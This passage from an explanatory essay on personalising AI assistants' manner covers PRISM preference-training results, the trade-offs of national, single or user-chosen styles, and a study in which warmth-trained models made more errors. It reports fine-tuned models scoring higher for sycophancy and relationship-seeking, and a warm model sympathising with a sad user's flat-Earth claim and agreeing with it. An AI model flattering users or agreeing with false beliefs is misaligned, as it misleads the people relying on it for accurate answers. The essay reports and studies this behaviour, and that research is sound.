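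- a version trained on those ratings that also learned a personal code for each rater;
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

The personal code is a blend of taste profiles that all users share:

code for a person = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …

All users share the profiles v, and each user has their own weights w. The system can therefore learn something about a user from only about 45 ratings, the average in PRISM, by working out who that user resembles.

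| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, training on everyone's preferences raised ratings by about four points, and the personal code added only another 1.5. Describing the user in the prompt lowered ratings, largely because those replies were shorter and people liked longer ones.

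Of these methods, this training has the clearest evidence of changing an assistant's own manner. On scales from 1 to 10, a judge model scored the two fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool). People rated replies higher when they showed more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Kirk and colleagues worry about how this affects users over time.

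An attempt to serve individuals from 52 countries produced, on average, more of the manner that assistants already have. Replies to some users may still have become more reserved. But the small benefit of the personal code suggests either that these people largely shared the same tastes or that 45 ratings were too few to find the differences.

### Local manners, one manner or a choice

One argument for local adaptation is that a single manner already suits some people and leaves everyone else to adjust, as the Indian writers did. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, adds that people who disagree with the majority on several things at once don't get what they want on any of them. Suppose 60% of users share the majority's taste on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and praise. If a model follows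 the majority, only 22% of users get what they want on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and 6% get it on none.

Using a single manner for each country has the same problem. Nationality is a poor guide to how outgoing someone is. National tastes for excitement differ more, but an assistant that treats every Japanese user as reserved will still misjudge many of them.

The problem is harder with migrants and bilingual people, because a developer usually has to guess a user's culture from their language or location. Neither would be enough to determine which manner suits the Iranian engineer in Toronto. A wrong guess may also offend more than a poor default would, since it shows users what the system has assumed about them.

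Local norms can be unfair, too. Agarwal and colleagues kept the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent thought men had more right to jobs than women, PLURAL contains replies defending that view. Training barely changed the models' views on gender equality, possibly because of earlier safety training, and the researchers leave open whether a closer match would be faithful representation or harmful bias. Manners raise a milder version of this question. An assistant that spoke more humbly to a director than to a cleaner would be following and reinforcing a rule that many societies recognise.

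A single manner has the advantage of being predictable. People can learn that an assistant's "Great work!" means very little and discount it. That is harder if the phrase means different things in different versions. A developer also has only one version to test.

Letting users choose avoids national labels, and people seem to like it. Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that rely on what users say or rate, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history. But anyone who hasn't chosen yet still gets the default, which in PRISM-X's own system is a generic code learned from everybody. Gârbacea concedes that personalised models could trap users in filter bubbles, fix their values in place or manipulate them, and proposes limits that no user's preferences can override.

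The argument for adapting by language is strongest where grammar makes speakers choose a level of politeness, as it does in Korean. Even there, an assistant could avoid reinforcing rank by speaking to directors and cleaners in the same polite style. The argument is much weaker for cheerfulness or the amount of praise, because people in the same country differ so much on these that asking them is safer than guessing.

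### What extra warmth does to accuracy

Changing a model's manner can also change whether its answers are right, no matter who chooses the manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating while keeping the facts the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies, then asked them questions on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

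Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the result by saying that errors rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. That range must describe particular models and conditions, because the average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they said they were sad. In the paper's example, a sad user says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

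Retraining alone doesn't explain the damage. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Asking for warmth in the prompt also did harm, but less of it and less consistently.

A developer could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. An accuracy test for a new manner therefore needs to include users who are upset or mistaken, in every language where the developer plans to use that manner.

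All five models date from 2024, and newer training methods may separate warmth from agreement better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Their definition of warmth is close to what Brown and Levinson call positive politeness. Nobody has run the same experiment on deference, although a model trained to lower itself before the user might be just as unlikely to tell the user they are wrong.
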